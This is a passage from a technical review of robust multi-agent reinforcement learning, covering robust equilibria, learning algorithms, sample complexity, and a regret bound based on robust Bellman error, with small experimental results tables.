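V(i,s) = max over πᵢ of min over Rᵢ of E[ Rᵢ(s,a) + γ V(i,s′) ]

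Here πᵢ gives the probabilities of agent i's actions in that state, Rᵢ is a reward function from agent i's uncertainty set, and the other agents follow their equilibrium policies. Nature chooses before the agents draw their actions, so randomising can help. Nature may also choose different rewards against different agents. Zhang and colleagues show that a robust equilibrium exists if the state and action sets are finite and the uncertainty sets are closed and bounded.

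An equilibrium can be a poor choice for a team that shares one reward. In the two-agent example, suppose nature picks the worse model after seeing the joint action. If agent 1 takes a with probability 1/4 and agent 2 takes a with probability 3/4, the team's expected value is 0.625, and neither agent can raise it alone. If both took a, the team would get 0.7.

Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, show why equilibria need robustness with an example in which a fisherman plays against officers who try to prevent illegal fishing. He loses his licence after 100 punishments. One parameter of the environment is 0.049 in city A and 0.051 in city B. The ordinary equilibrium for city A ends with the loss of the licence, while the one for city B ends with no punishment. The robust equilibrium is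 the same in both cities. Shi and colleagues let each agent choose the size of its own uncertainty set, so a cautious agent can prepare for larger changes than a bold one. This suits agents with separate interests, but Qu and colleagues point out that it can break the alignment a team needs.

### Learning a robust equilibrium

A single agent can work out its greedy policy from its own action values. In a game, an agent's best action also depends on what the others will do, which depends on their values. Zhang and colleagues' version of Q-learning therefore stores every agent's values and computes an equilibrium at each update, which can be very slow. Their convergence proof, given for two agents, requires that the equilibria used throughout training either give every agent its highest possible return or leave each agent at least as well off when the other deviates. They call these assumptions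 restrictive.

An actor-critic method handles larger problems, with another network playing the role of nature. This network supplies the rewards in the critic's targets and learns to lower the agent's return. A penalty keeps these rewards close to those the agent observes.

This method was tested on simple simulated games with noisy rewards. In one game, an agent tries to stay on a target while an adversary pushes it away. The table shows the average number of steps per episode that the agent spent on the target against an adversary trained in the ordinary way.

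| Noise level | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.76 | 5.05 |
| 1 | 6.23 | 10.15 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 7.21 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 5.35 |

The robust agent did better than the ordinary agent at every level of noise, but without noise it spent about 70% less time on the target. In another game, where three agents had to cover three landmarks, robust training reduced performance almost not at all without noise and led to a much higher success rate with noise.

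This experiment mostly tests learning from noisy rewards. The noise is centred on the true reward, so it doesn't make any action worse on average. The nature network fits the observed rewards and can average out the noise before the rewards reach the critic, which may explain much of the benefit. A test of worst-case return would have to change the expected rewards after training.

Shi and colleagues' algorithm for finding a robust equilibrium needs a number of samples that grows with the number of joint actions, which is 9,765,625 for ten agents with five actions each. In *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Jiao and Li (2024) give an algorithm whose sample requirement grows instead with the sum of the agents' action counts, which is 50 in this example. Their result applies to contamination sets and to a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate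 through a shared random signal and no agent can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. For a fixed number of agents, no algorithm can guarantee finding such an equilibrium with substantially fewer samples.

### Robust Bellman errors and equilibrium

*Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, September 2026) connects Bellman error to the quality of an equilibrium. Rewards are known, transitions are uncertain, and the agents learn by acting in the training environment. The equilibrium gap of a joint policy is the most that any agent could raise its own worst-case return by changing only its own policy. Regret is the sum of these gaps over all training episodes.

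Their error measure is the robust Bellman error, which can reach zero even when the possible models disagree. A small error on past data must still say something about the policies the agents will try next. Ghosh and colleagues express this with a coefficient d, which is the smallest number that makes the following inequality true for every μ above 0:

total overestimate of value ≤ (total squared robust Bellman error on earlier data)/μ + μd + cHd

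Here H is the number of steps in an episode and c is a constant. If d is small, low errors on earlier episodes prevent large overestimates in later ones.

In each episode, the algorithm estimates every agent's worst-case value under every deterministic joint policy. It then subtracts a penalty for robust Bellman error above the lowest level the function class can achieve, much as in the correction by Antos and colleagues. The agents play an equilibrium of the game with these adjusted values and add the results to their data. Ghosh and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore roughly halves the bound on average regret per episode, apart from an approximation error.

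The proof assumes that applying the robust Bellman operator to any function in the class gives another function in the class, and that a second family of functions can approximate the worst-case calculation. It also assumes that the uncertainty can change how likely the next states are but cannot add states that never occur in training, because the agents would have no data about them. The algorithm also needs a routine that solves the game in every episode.

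That game can be very large. With ten states, two actions and a single step, each agent has 1,024 deterministic policies, so four agents have about a trillion joint policies. Ghosh and colleagues stress that their bound has no explicit term for the number of states or joint actions, but it includes the logarithm of the number of deterministic joint policies. That logarithm grows in proportion to the number of states unless the designer restricts the policies.

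The experiment used a simpler method: each of four agents learned its own values, without a routine to solve the game. Each agent chose a safe or a risky action. A risky choice could earn more but raised the probability that the whole team would fall into a trap. If all four took the risk, that probability was 0.6 in training and 1 under the shift reported below.

| | Return without a shift | Return after a shift of 0.4 |
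|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.392 | 0.063 |
| Robust training | 0.338 | 0.277 |

Both teams used the same type of network and differed only in whether their targets allowed for a shift, so this comparison isolates the effect of the robust target better than the warehouse and traffic tests do. In a separate set of runs, larger uncertainty sets did little harm. The return after the shift rose from 0.037 with ordinary training to 0.214 with the smallest set, and stayed between 0.254 and 0.262 with the larger ones. Each setting had only three training runs, so the differences among the larger sets are not meaningful. Ghosh and colleagues measured returns but not the equilibrium gap, so the experiment supports the robust target but does not test the regret bound.
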